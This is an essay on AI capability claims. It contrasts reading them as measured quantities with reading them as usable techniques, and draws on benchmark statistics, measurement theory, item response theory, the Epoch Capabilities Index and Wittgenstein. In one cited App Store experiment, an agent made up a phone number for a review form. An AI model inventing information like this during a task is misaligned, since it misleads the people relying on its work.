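# What AI capability claims state: measured quantities or usable techniques

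## What people claim when they say an AI system can do a task

A capability claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do some task, such as fixing a fault in a program, proving a theorem or planning an attack on a computer network. Companies make these claims when they release products, testers make them in published evaluations, and governments and customers act on them. Two people can make the same claim in the same words and mean different things. One means that testing has measured a quantity, like the breaking load of a cable, while the other means that some way of using the system gets the task done. The intended meaning determines what counts as evidence for the claim and how much a failed test counts against it.

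### Basic terms

Most of the claims now in dispute concern large language models. Such a model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, and it learns its behaviour through training on a very large body of data. A system is what people actually use, usually a model plus other software. The most important piece of that software is the harness, or scaffold, which gives the model prompts (written instructions), tools, memory and limits while it works on a task. An agent is a system that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together.

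A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a system's answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the system got right. Elicitation is the search for prompts, tools or further training that bring out a model's best performance on a task. Some official testers use the word a little more loosely. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to raise performance to the level their question requires, which may be below the model's best. Elicitation matters because results from a prompt that suits a model badly are very little evidence of what a better prompt would have produced.

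A capability claim therefore needs to specify what "this model" refers to. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, ask for two kinds of detail. The first is the model's identity, which covers its name, its version and whether someone has trained it further for a special purpose. The second is what they call its operational context, which covers the settings, tools and means of access it had during the test, and how much text or how many queries it was allowed. Everyday capability claims usually leave out most of this.

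### Four forms of claim

People most commonly say that an AI system "can" do a task, without giving a number or any conditions. Economists who want to know which jobs AI might change have tried to make this claim more exact. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a study of labour demand, rates each task statement from a US database of occupations on a scale of 0 to 100, where 100 means that a current leading language model with typical tools can perform the task as stated, from start to finish, at a professional standard. This definition specifies several conditions, including the date, since the rating is relative to the best models at the time of scoring, but it still uses the word "can". The ratings are also judgements about descriptions of work rather than counts of successes at the work itself.

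A second form of claim is a score, such as 84% of the questions on a certain benchmark answered correctly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in the set, while generalized accuracy is performance across the larger population of similar questions from which the set might have come. Someone who quotes 84% may mean either, and the uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because it includes the chance involved in which questions the benchmark's makers picked.

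People also report a single success. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build a simple iPhone application and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where some login details were stored. It also made up a phone number for the review form. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was for developing the application and nearly all the rest was for repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A result like this shows that the task is possible in the real setting, but it gives almost no idea of how often further attempts would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues are clear that such runs cannot be used to rank agents.

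The last form of claim is a comparison, that one system is better at the task than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attempts to provoke bad behaviour from AI systems, argues that testing both systems with the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient to support such a claim. The same prompt may work well for one model and badly for another. The International Network keeps the grading the same in every case but lets the prompts differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Sampling also matters. NIST analysed 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Results may therefore support the claim that model A did better on this test without supporting the claim that it is better at this sort of question.

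### Two readings of one sentence

On the measurement reading, someone who says "this model can add two eight-digit numbers" is reporting the value of a quantity that the model has, namely how often its answers are right under stated conditions. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) comes close to this view when it defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and calls it observable and measurable through benchmarks. The claim about addition contains no number, so the measurement reading has to add a cut-off, such as 95% of sums correct.

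Read as a claim about a technique, the sentence means that some way of using the model gets the sum. A technique is a repeatable way of getting a result. One person can teach it to another, people can carry it out well or badly, and they can check its results. If asking the model to write and run a short program reliably gives the right total, the sentence is true, even if other ways of asking fail.

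The readings treat each of the four forms differently.

| Form of claim | The addition example | Measurement reading | Technique reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare "can" | "This model can add two eight-digit numbers" | Its accuracy, under conditions still to be stated, is above some cut-off | Some way of using it reliably gives the sum |
| Score | "It gets 76% of such sums right" | Its accuracy under the test's conditions is about 76% | The tester's way of asking gives the sum about three times in four |
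| One success | "It added these two numbers correctly" | Its accuracy is above zero | One way of asking has worked once, and may or may not work again |
| Comparison | "It adds better than that model" | One accuracy is higher than the other, under conditions fair to both | The best known way of using one model beats the best known way of using the other |

For example, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested addition in *AI-rithmetic*. They gave models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, pairs of numbers of every length from one digit to 100, with 100 problems at each length, and told them to write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and by 20 digits most of the models were making errors at a noticeable rate. More than half of each model's mistakes came from misaligning the numbers or carrying incorrectly. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that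 could run code did much better because it usually wrote a short program to find the sum. It still made occasional mistakes when it didn't use a program or miscopied the program's answer.

The clearest evidence for numbers of about eight digits is older. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight worked examples before each problem. These models split a long number into three-digit chunks starting from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Adding commas makes the chunks start from the right, as 8, 302 and 080, so the columns line up. This change alone raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

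Suppose a tester fixes the conditions as plain digits and no tools, with a cut-off of 95%. On the measurement reading, the claim that GPT-3.5 could add such numbers was false. Yet Singh and Strouse also found that the same model did nearly as well as with ready-made commas if the examples led it to rewrite the numbers with commas first and then add. That is a technique in the full sense. Anyone can learn it in a minute, and for a user content with an occasional error it makes the claim true. (A user doing a company's accounts would not be content, so the technique reading needs a standard too; the word "reliably" brings one in.)

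The disagreement can also go the other way. If the tester sets the cut-off at half of all sums, a score of 75.6% passes, and the claim is true as a report of a quantity. But a user who can only type plain digits and take the reply has no way to get a sum they can trust. Trying again doesn't help much. In Anthropic's example, a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The chance that at least one of the three attempts succeeds is about 98%, if the attempts are independent, but that helps only a user who can tell which answer is right, which for addition more or less requires a calculator.

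The measurement reading concerns what happens under one set of conditions, while the technique reading concerns whether any suitable way of working exists. Both readings allow for tools. A tester can include a tool in the stated conditions and measure accuracy with it, as Bie and colleagues did with the version that ran code.

A fair objection to counting the program is that the computer did the adding and the model only supplied the instructions. Bie and colleagues partly agree. They treat reliance on specialized tools as a sign that the models lack a dependable method of their own, and they think an intelligent system's answers should not depend much on how a question is worded, as long as the intent is clear. This seems right for a scientist studying the model, but someone totaling invoices has no reason to care where the adding took place. The scientist is making a claim about the model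 and the person with the invoices is making one about the whole system, so both may be correct.

### The score, the attribute and the procedure

Part of the trouble is that people use "capability" to mean three things. One is the score, which is calculated from graded answers. Bie and colleagues had a program remove any commas from each reply, find the run of digits closest to the true sum, and count the reply as correct only if the match was exact. Given that rule and 100 replies, the percentage is certain, but the rule was a choice, and a lenient one. When the true sum was 1234, a reply that suggested 1234 but settled on 9999 still counted as correct.

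The attribute people take the score to measure is the model's ability to add or, more ambitiously, its grasp of arithmetic. Nobody observes this directly. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that evaluators often present benchmark results as direct measurements when they are inferences, because treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes some theory of what capability is. The GPT-3.5 results support this. In a larger set of problems with plain digits, the model got only 8.25% right when the sum had more digits than either of the numbers added, and about 94% right otherwise. Around three in five random pairs of eight-digit numbers have a nine-digit sum, so at those rates a test made up only of random eight-digit pairs would have produced a score nearer 40% than 75%. Even if each of these percentages is calculated correctly,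 it is far from obvious which one measures the model's ability to add.

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls arithmetic accuracy a criterion, which testers can measure directly, and contrasts it with a construct such as intelligence, which they can only infer. That is reasonable if someone has clearly described the class of problems being tested. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) complain that people in machine learning tend to skip this step. They want evaluators to turn a loose background concept (being good at sums) into a precise one (giving the exact total of two whole numbers of a given length, without tools) before they move on to a test and its individual results. Validity is how well the evidence supports what people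 conclude from a score.

The procedure is a short set of instructions, such as "Rewrite both numbers with commas, then add them." A tester can find its success rate by following it many times, but someone could know that rate exactly without knowing what to type. Many people also use a procedure every day without ever counting how often it fails. One sample claim in the Stanford HAI guide, that a model "can be used as a calculator", is about a procedure, although the suggested evidence for it is a measured accuracy.

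### Who relies on capability claims

Buyers probably need procedures most. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and the engineers who fit systems into existing software among the users of evaluation reports. An agreement between NIST and the General Services Administration, a US government agency, provides for evaluation support when federal bodies buy AI. A buyer wants to know whether the product will do the firm's work with the firm's staff and tools, and how often someone will have to correct the results. A general accuracy figure is a poor guide to this unless the test resembled the work.

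Researchers have more use for a quantity because they want to track progress from year to year and show that a new method beats an old one. For that they need fixed conditions, even ones no sensible user would work under. This is why testing an AI system on addition without a calculator is good science.

Regulators need both kinds of claim. Carro and colleagues note that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act refer to benchmarks, and a legal rule needs a number that two laboratories can reproduce. But regulators also want warning of what is coming, and for that purpose one well-documented success, such as the App Store run, may be more useful than an average over hundreds of easier tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes policymakers as having to assess AI capabilities from a patchwork of benchmarks and other sources, with results that depend heavily on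 the test examples and the prompt.

Some developers set safety thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will add safeguards. These developers need to know whether anyone with patience and the right tools could get the system to do the harmful task. An average score under standard conditions may look reassuring even if someone could.

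## What a number must satisfy to measure a capability

On the measurement reading, a capability is a quantity. Any test with a marking scheme produces numbers, but a number can be exact and reproducible, like a telephone number, without being the value of any quantity. Scientists and philosophers have argued for well over a century about what makes a number a measurement. Their answers determine which comparisons between AI systems a set of scores can support.

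### Quantities and scales

The standard reference in the physical sciences is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (metrology is the science of measurement), published by a joint committee of international scientific and standards bodies. It defines a quantity as a property whose magnitude can be expressed as a number and a reference, usually a unit. Measuring means obtaining by experiment one or more values that can reasonably be attributed to a quantity. This requires a description of the quantity, a procedure and a calibrated instrument. The quantity to be measured is called the measurand, and its description must include any conditions that affect it. For example, a description of a steel rod's length must include the temperature, because the rod is slightly longer at 30°C than at 20°C.

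By this standard, a success rate is a valid measurand if the tester has fixed the class of problems and the test conditions. Treating the same percentage as the value of the model's mathematical ability is harder to justify, because it is an open question whether that ability is a quantity and, if so, whether it increases with the percentage.

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens defined measurement much more loosely, as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. A British committee had debated for most of the 1930s whether anyone could measure sensations, without reaching agreement. Stevens thought the dispute could be resolved by recognising several kinds of measurement. Each kind allows certain changes to the numbers, and a conclusion is meaningful only if it still holds after those changes.

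| Type of scale | Permitted change to the numbers | What survives the change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Replace each label with any other unique label | Which things share a label | Footballers' shirt numbers |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | The order | Scratch hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, then add a constant | Order and the relative sizes of differences | Temperature in Celsius |
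| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | All of these, and ratios | Length, mass |

A rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 20°C, whether measured in Celsius (20 degrees against 10) or Fahrenheit (36 against 18). But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Under Stevens's scheme, scores support a claim that one model is "much better" than another only if the claim stays true under every permitted change of scale.

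### One pair of improvements on two scales

Suppose one model's accuracy on a benchmark rises from 50% to 60% and another's rises from 90% to 95%. The first model's gain is twice as large in percentage points.

Statisticians often work with log-odds instead. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An accuracy of 50% means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while 60% means odds of 1.5 and log-odds of 0.41. At 90% the odds are 9 and the log-odds 2.20, and at 95% they are 19 and 2.94. The improvement from 90% to 95% is therefore larger in log-odds than the improvement from 50% to 60% (0.75 against 0.41), although it is smaller in percentage points.

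Both scales are valid, and which one is useful depends on what someone wants to do with the model. A firm that pays a clerk to correct every wrong answer saves ten corrections per hundred answers when accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but only five when it rises from 90% to 95%. For a job with ten independent steps that must all succeed, however, raising accuracy per step from 50% to 60% increases the chance of finishing from 0.1% to 0.6%, while raising it from 90% to 95% increases that chance from 35% to 60%.

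Converting accuracy to log-odds preserves the order of models on a single benchmark, because a higher percentage always means higher log-odds, but it can change how much better one model appears than another. Across several benchmarks, even the order can change. If model A scores 50% on one benchmark and 95% on another, while model B scores 60% and 90%, then B has the higher average accuracy, 75% against 72.5%, but A has the higher average log-odds, 1.47 against 1.30. Ranking models by their average accuracy across several benchmarks assumes that a percentage point is worth the same everywhere, and the ranking may depend on that assumption.

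### Relations among numbers and relations among things

The representational theory of measurement explains what entitles someone to an interval or a ratio scale, which Stevens did not do in any detail. Its fullest statement is *Foundations of Measurement* (1971) by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky. In this theory, numbers measure an attribute when relations among the numbers mirror relations people can observe among the things measured. Rods are the usual example. When two rods are side by side, one sticks out further, which gives an order. Two rods laid end to end make a longer rod, which gives a kind of addition. If the rods behave consistently (for instance, adding the same rod to both sides never reverses a comparison), one can prove that each rod can be given a number so that longer rods get larger numbers and two rods end to end get the sum of their numbers. One can also prove that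 any two such assignments differ only by a constant factor, as centimetres and inches do, so the ratio scale follows from how rods behave.

Lengths can be added by laying rods end to end, but there is no comparable way to add the abilities of two language models. The physicist Norman Campbell thought that the lack of such an operation ruled out real measurement of mental attributes. Luce and Tukey (1964) showed in *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* that measurement is possible without one. Their method applies when two factors together determine the order of some outcome, as a model's ability and a task's easiness might determine the order of success rates. If that order meets certain conditions, both factors can be measured on interval scales.

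The best known of these conditions is double cancellation. Take models A, B and C and tasks 1, 2 and 3. Suppose A does at least as well on task 2 as B does on task 1, and B does at least as well on task 3 as C does on task 2. The condition then requires A to do at least as well on task 3 as C does on task 1. If ability and easiness add up, this follows from adding the two inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides. If the success rates clearly violate the condition, no assignment of numbers to the models and tasks can make success depend on their sum. The test uses only the order of the success rates, so it doesn't assume in advance that ability and easiness add up.

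### Michell's objection

Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, has argued since the 1980s that psychology skipped this kind of test. *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997) divides measurement into two tasks. The scientific task is to find out whether an attribute is a quantity, and the instrumental task is to build something that measures it. Michell says psychologists went straight to the instrumental task. Stevens's definition made this look respectable, because it counts any assignment of numerals by a rule as measurement.

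The objection is strong because things can be ranked by an attribute even if the differences between them have no size. People may agree on which of three arguments is most convincing and which is least, even if there is no fact about whether the gaps between them are equal. Likewise, a reliable ranking of AI models by ability would not show that the gap between any two of them has a size.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) replied to Michell in *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological*. They argue that a statistical model with a quantitative ability in it predicts how people will answer, and those predictions can fail. Psychologists therefore test the assumption of quantity together with the rest of the model, much as other scientists test several hypotheses at once. This seems right, but a good fit is weak evidence for a quantity when a model without one would have fitted just as well.

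A more relaxed reply is that the assumption is a working convenience, to keep as long as the resulting numbers predict things people want to know. Someone who only wants predictions can stop there, although predictive success does not by itself give a difference of ten points a meaning. (Another psychologist, Michael Maraun, thinks no experiment could settle the dispute, since whether people measure something depends on the rules for using its concept.)

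### How temperature became measurable

Scientists built instruments for temperature before they had established it as a quantity, so Michell's demand would rule out that history if it required them to establish the quantity first. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, tells the history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The first instruments were thermoscopes, which had no numbers and showed only that one thing was hotter than another. To add numbers, people needed fixed points. Boiling water was a poor one because its temperature varied with the vessel and the dissolved air, so in 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended using the steam instead.

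Fixed points on a thermometer do not determine the degrees between them. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at freezing and boiling disagree at temperatures between those points, because the liquids do not expand in proportion to each other. To find out which expands evenly with temperature, one would already need to know the temperature. In the 1840s, the French experimenter Victor Regnault avoided this problem by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault used air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, without reference to any particular substance, and experimenters could use this definition to correct the air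 thermometer.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a better one, then use the better one to find the earlier standard's errors. This precedent is encouraging for AI evaluation because crude scores could likewise lead to a measure of a real quantity. But early thermometers had two advantages that benchmarks may lack. Different liquids gave roughly similar readings, and steam did not change because people were studying it. Developers, in contrast, train their models with popular benchmarks in mind.

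### Item response theory

Educational testers have long had to compare people who sat different exams. Their main tool is item response theory, which, according to the Educational Testing Service booklet *Basic concepts of item response theory* (2020), many large testing programmes use to construct and score their tests. An item is a single question. The theory relates the chance of a correct answer to an ability that belongs to the test-taker and to features that belong to the item:

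P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, a, controls how sharply the item separates people just below its difficulty from people just above it. The guessing rate, c, is 0.2 for a multiple-choice question with five options and zero when guessing is hopeless. With c at zero and a at 1, someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, rising to 73% for someone one unit above it and 88% for someone two units above. Nobody observes θ, a or b, so a computer searches for the values that best account for which people got which items right. Overlap between test papers puts everyone on one scale.

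When c is zero, the log-odds of success equal a(θ − b). The difference in log-odds between two people on the same item is then a times the difference in their abilities, because the item's difficulty cancels. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed the version in which a is the same for every item, so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question, easy or hard. This is probably the best argument for an interval scale of ability, since a unit means the same thing everywhere on the scale. The Rasch model also satisfies the order conditions that Luce and Tukey laid down.

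Michell objects to it by imagining that the items are improved until everyone above an item's difficulty passes it and everyone below fails. The data would then give the order of the people and the items but not the distances between them. The information about distance must therefore have come from people's irregular successes and failures, and it would be odd if better measurement destroyed a quantity. The reply is that the irregularity may be part of the ability. This reply is more convincing for language models than for people, because a tester can put the same question to the same model a thousand times from the same starting state, which is impossible with a student who remembers the question. The resulting success rate is a property of that model under those settings.

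### How many abilities there are

Item response theory in this form gives each test-taker one ability. Latent factor models allow for several. A latent factor is an attribute nobody observes, and the model treats each test result as a weighted sum of factors plus an error:

x = Lf + e

The list x holds a system's scores on the tests, f holds its values on the factors, L holds the weights, called loadings, and e holds what is specific to each test. Statisticians estimate the loadings from the correlations between scores. If models that do well on algebra problems tend to do well on geometry problems, one factor with high loadings on both would explain that correlation.

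Scores on different AI benchmarks correlate strongly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2025), describes two analyses of such correlations. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues tested 29 language models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, although the statistical fit was poor for such a small sample. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac examined 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. This factor closely resembles general intelligence in people, but it is weaker evidence of an underlying quantity than it may seem, because the factor model assumes that its factors are quantities, and benchmarks that only ranked the models in a similar order would also correlate positively.

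Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly reflected model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, but size (the number of adjustable values, or parameters) is a feature of how engineers built a model rather than an ability. Kearns therefore proposed a structured capabilities model, in which size influences latent capabilities and those capabilities influence the scores, with room for error. The scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that stopped taking entries in March 2025. Kearns used 4,395 models and 19 groups of multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from logical deduction to spotting sarcasm.

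Unlike the ordinary factor model, the structured one includes size and uses scores that Kearns converted from percentages to log-odds after adjusting for guessing. The main factors explained the following shares of the common variation.

| Version of the model | Largest factor | Next largest | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, without size | 72% | 16% | small |
| Log-odds, without size | 41% | 37% | 14% |
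| Log-odds, with size | 41% | 36% | 14% |

The dominant factor disappears in the structured model, but it disappears just as completely when the scores are in log-odds and size is left out. This suggests that the change from percentages to log-odds removed it. The main factors in the structured model also still correlate with size. So the choice between percentages and log-odds, which reversed the two improvements above, also seems to determine whether the data contain one big ability or two of about equal weight.

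The other comparisons gave mixed results. Two standard criteria that trade off fit against complexity favour the models that include size, while the ordinary measures of fit favour those that leave it out. Kearns also hid each group of questions in turn, fitted the relation between capabilities and scores on the weakest 80% of results, and predicted the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for its main rival, which summarises scores without allowing for error in individual tests. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single group of questions. Ilić and Gignac had cut 3,862 leaderboard entries to 591 to remove near-duplicates, whereas Kearns kept all 4,395 models with complete results, so that number overstates how much independent evidence there is.

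### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, gives each model a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method. The researchers wanted a scale that stays useful after individual benchmarks become too easy, as most do within a few years or even months, and that can compare models that have no benchmarks in common.

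The inputs are whole-benchmark scores, since answers to individual questions are often unavailable. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so fewer than one in five of the possible combinations had a result. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the current index gives the number of benchmarks as 41. The formula is the one from item response theory with a benchmark in place of a question:

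expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version estimates all three together using Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible values for each. For each model, Epoch AI publishes the average of the plausible capability values with a 90% interval. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. The calculation does not use release dates or the amount of computing power used in training.

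Ho and colleagues' model assumes that every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness, and that one number captures a model's capability. They say outright that the second assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. The model still fits tolerably well, accounting for about 81% of the variation on average among benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Its errors follow a pattern. Claude models score higher than predicted on a programming benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models score higher than predicted on images.

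Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does stretching the whole scale and shrinking the slopes to match. Epoch AI therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, as Celsius did, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the paper's original scale, GPT-5 was at 2.65. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 150 does not mean that a model is 15% more capable than one at 130.

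How much a gap on the index changes scores depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The formula also resolves the earlier puzzle. On WeirdML, moving from 50% to 60% takes about 5 index points and moving from 90% to 95% takes about 9, so the improvement at the top counts as larger, entirely because of the shape of the curve.

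### Whether capability has a good y-axis

Epoch AI says that the index's scale is linear, so that in theory a 10-point jump should be equally impressive at 100 and at 140, and that a change in the trend's slope means faster or slower progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that any quantity plotted on the vertical axis of a progress chart is an interval scale of capability. Earlier that year, Lizka (2026) had argued in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that slopes and turning points in such charts mean nothing real unless the scores have natural units, and most scores do not.

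Lewis distinguishes the link between a test's numbers and whatever the test measures from the link between that and what people care about. Both links can be approximate if we only want to say which of two models is better. If I get six answers right on a maths test and you get four, I am probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call me 50% better. Claims about how much better one model is require both links to be almost exact, and Lewis thinks neither is.

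The index depends on the shape of the curve that links it to the scores. Lewis cites a comparison from Ho and colleagues' own paper in which a straight line with cut-offs at 0% and 100% fitted the benchmark data as well as the S-shaped curve did, with values of about 0.87 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Going from 50% to 60% is twice as large an improvement as going from 90% to 95% on the straight line, but about half as large on the S-shaped curve, and the data do not show which is right. If each benchmark may have a differently shaped curve, which seems reasonable for tests as different as chess puzzles and programming jobs, the scores determine only the order of the models.

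Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards, which suggests that AI progress sped up. Lewis points out that benchmarks released from 2024 on are about one and a half times as steep as the older ones, and that many of them test the step-by-step reasoning that developers were starting to train into their models. Part of the acceleration could therefore come from the change in tests. Lewis says this is far from conclusive, because the statistical model may have allowed correctly for the steeper benchmarks. However, Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without one, which weakens the evidence that progress sped up.

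The best defence of an interval scale is the Rasch model. If someone assembled benchmarks of equal steepness and showed that models' success rates on them satisfied double cancellation, a unit of capability would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. Michell's scientific job would then be done, at least for that set. Lewis accepts that this would be an interval scale, but objects that it would measure how well models answer benchmark questions, which may vary quite unevenly with their mathematical ability.

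I think this objection holds for capability in general but not for many narrower claims. Lewis grants that being good at a competitive game is very close to winning it, so a rating based on wins measures more or less what people mean. The same is true of any task where people want only the result. If a firm cares about the proportion of its invoices that a system totals correctly, that proportion is already on a ratio scale, with a true zero and a natural unit, and there is no separate invoicing ability that it might misrepresent.

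Even the Rasch model leaves the choice of scale to convention. An advocate of these models argues in *The Five ‘S’s to Rasch Measurement* that moving between odds and log-odds is trivial, since the relations among people and items stay the same. Those relations do stay the same, but the spacing changes. Log-odds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are odds of about 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20, so a series of models that improves by equal steps in log-odds improves exponentially in odds. Epoch AI similarly notes that a gain of 5 points on the index once corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon reported by METR, another research organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. People who call AI progress steady and people who call it exponential may therefore be describing the same models on different scales.

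The order of the models is much better supported than the intervals between them. Lewis finds that the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models by index value, so the broad picture barely depends on the intervals. He also allows that people can often tell a large gap from a small one without a formula, but their impressions sometimes disagree with the index. Many people found the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while Ho and colleagues estimated that the later jump was possibly twice as large. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data had made the estimates for older models unreliable.

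There is no independent way to tell whether the index or the impressions are right, just as early users of thermometers could not tell whether mercury or alcohol was right. Regnault's test would be sensible here. Someone could build two indices from entirely separate sets of benchmarks, assign the same two models the same scores on both, and check whether the indices agree on the sizes of the gaps between all the other models. If they disagreed by more than the sampling error, at least one would not be an interval scale of the capability both were supposed to measure.

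## Ability, technique and measurement in the philosophy of practice

Regnault had no independent way to check the temperature, so he compared thermometers with one another and took agreement among their results as evidence that an instrument was sound. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) makes the stronger claim that people would not call an activity measuring at all unless its results were fairly constant. The book also gives an account of what it is to be able to do something, which has very little to do with quantities.

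### Knowing, being able and mastering a technique

In §150, Wittgenstein notes that the grammar of "knows" is closely related to that of "can" and "is able to", and also to that of "understands", which he glosses in brackets as "'Mastery' of a technique". By the grammar of a word he means the rules people follow in using it, including what they accept as grounds for applying it. So he is claiming that we decide whether someone knows the alphabet much as we decide whether someone can swim.

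The remark belongs to a long example in which a pupil learns to write the natural numbers, first by copying 0 to 9 and then by continuing without help. The teacher will say that he can do it when he often gets the series right, but not if he gets it right once in a hundred attempts (§145). There is no particular number the pupil must reach before the teacher can say so. Wittgenstein objects to treating the ability as a state inside the pupil that produces the right numbers. If knowing the alphabet were a state of some apparatus in the mind or brain, we ought to be able to establish that someone was in it either by examining how the apparatus is built or by watching what it does (§149). Teachers use only the second method, and nobody regards their judgments as guesses.

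In another example, one person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and a second says "Now I can go on" (§151). The second person may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just felt that the series was easy. None of these events is the ability, since the formula might occur to someone who did not know how to use it. The background justifies the words "I can go on", for instance that the speaker has learnt algebra and used such formulas before (§179).

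Wittgenstein also considers a teacher who trains pupils to read aloud (§157). When a beginner gets a word right, the teacher calls it an accident. If the pupil keeps getting words right, the teacher eventually says he can read. Wittgenstein thinks the question of which word the pupil really read first has no answer unless somebody makes a rule, such as counting from the start of the first run of 50 correct words. Interpreting "this model can add" as a measurement requires the same kind of cut-off, which people choose rather than discover.

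A technique in Wittgenstein's sense is something a teacher can pass on and an outsider can check, as with long division. Not every ability is like this. Suppose someone follows a line by waiting for an inner voice to say which way to go. He could not teach anyone else to follow it as he does, or tell them that they had gone wrong (§232). Late in the book, Wittgenstein discusses people who are good at telling real feeling from pretence. They learn this through experience and the occasional tip from someone wiser, but he says that what they acquire "is not a technique". There are rules, but they don't form a system, and only experienced people can apply them properly. Anyone who treats every ability as a technique will therefore have trouble explaining good judgement.

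### Following a rule

The pupil who learnt the natural numbers goes on to learn other series. Told to add 2 each time, he does well in exercises up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012 (§185). The teacher protests, and the pupil says he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples is useless because they all fit what he is doing, which is to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on.

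The teacher didn't think of writing 1002 after 1000 when he gave the order, let alone 100036 after 100034, though he may insist that he meant the pupil to do so. He could explain that the pupil should write every second number, but the pupil could misapply that explanation too. If people could follow a rule only by interpreting it, each interpretation would need another one to support it. Any action could then be made to fit any rule, and nobody could obey or break one (§201).

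Wittgenstein answers that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases. A person follows a signpost because they have learnt to react to signposts in a certain way, and because there is a regular custom of using them (§198). Following a rule is therefore a practice, and thinking that one is following a rule is not the same as following it (§202). He adds that there could not have been only one occasion in history on which one person followed a rule (§199).

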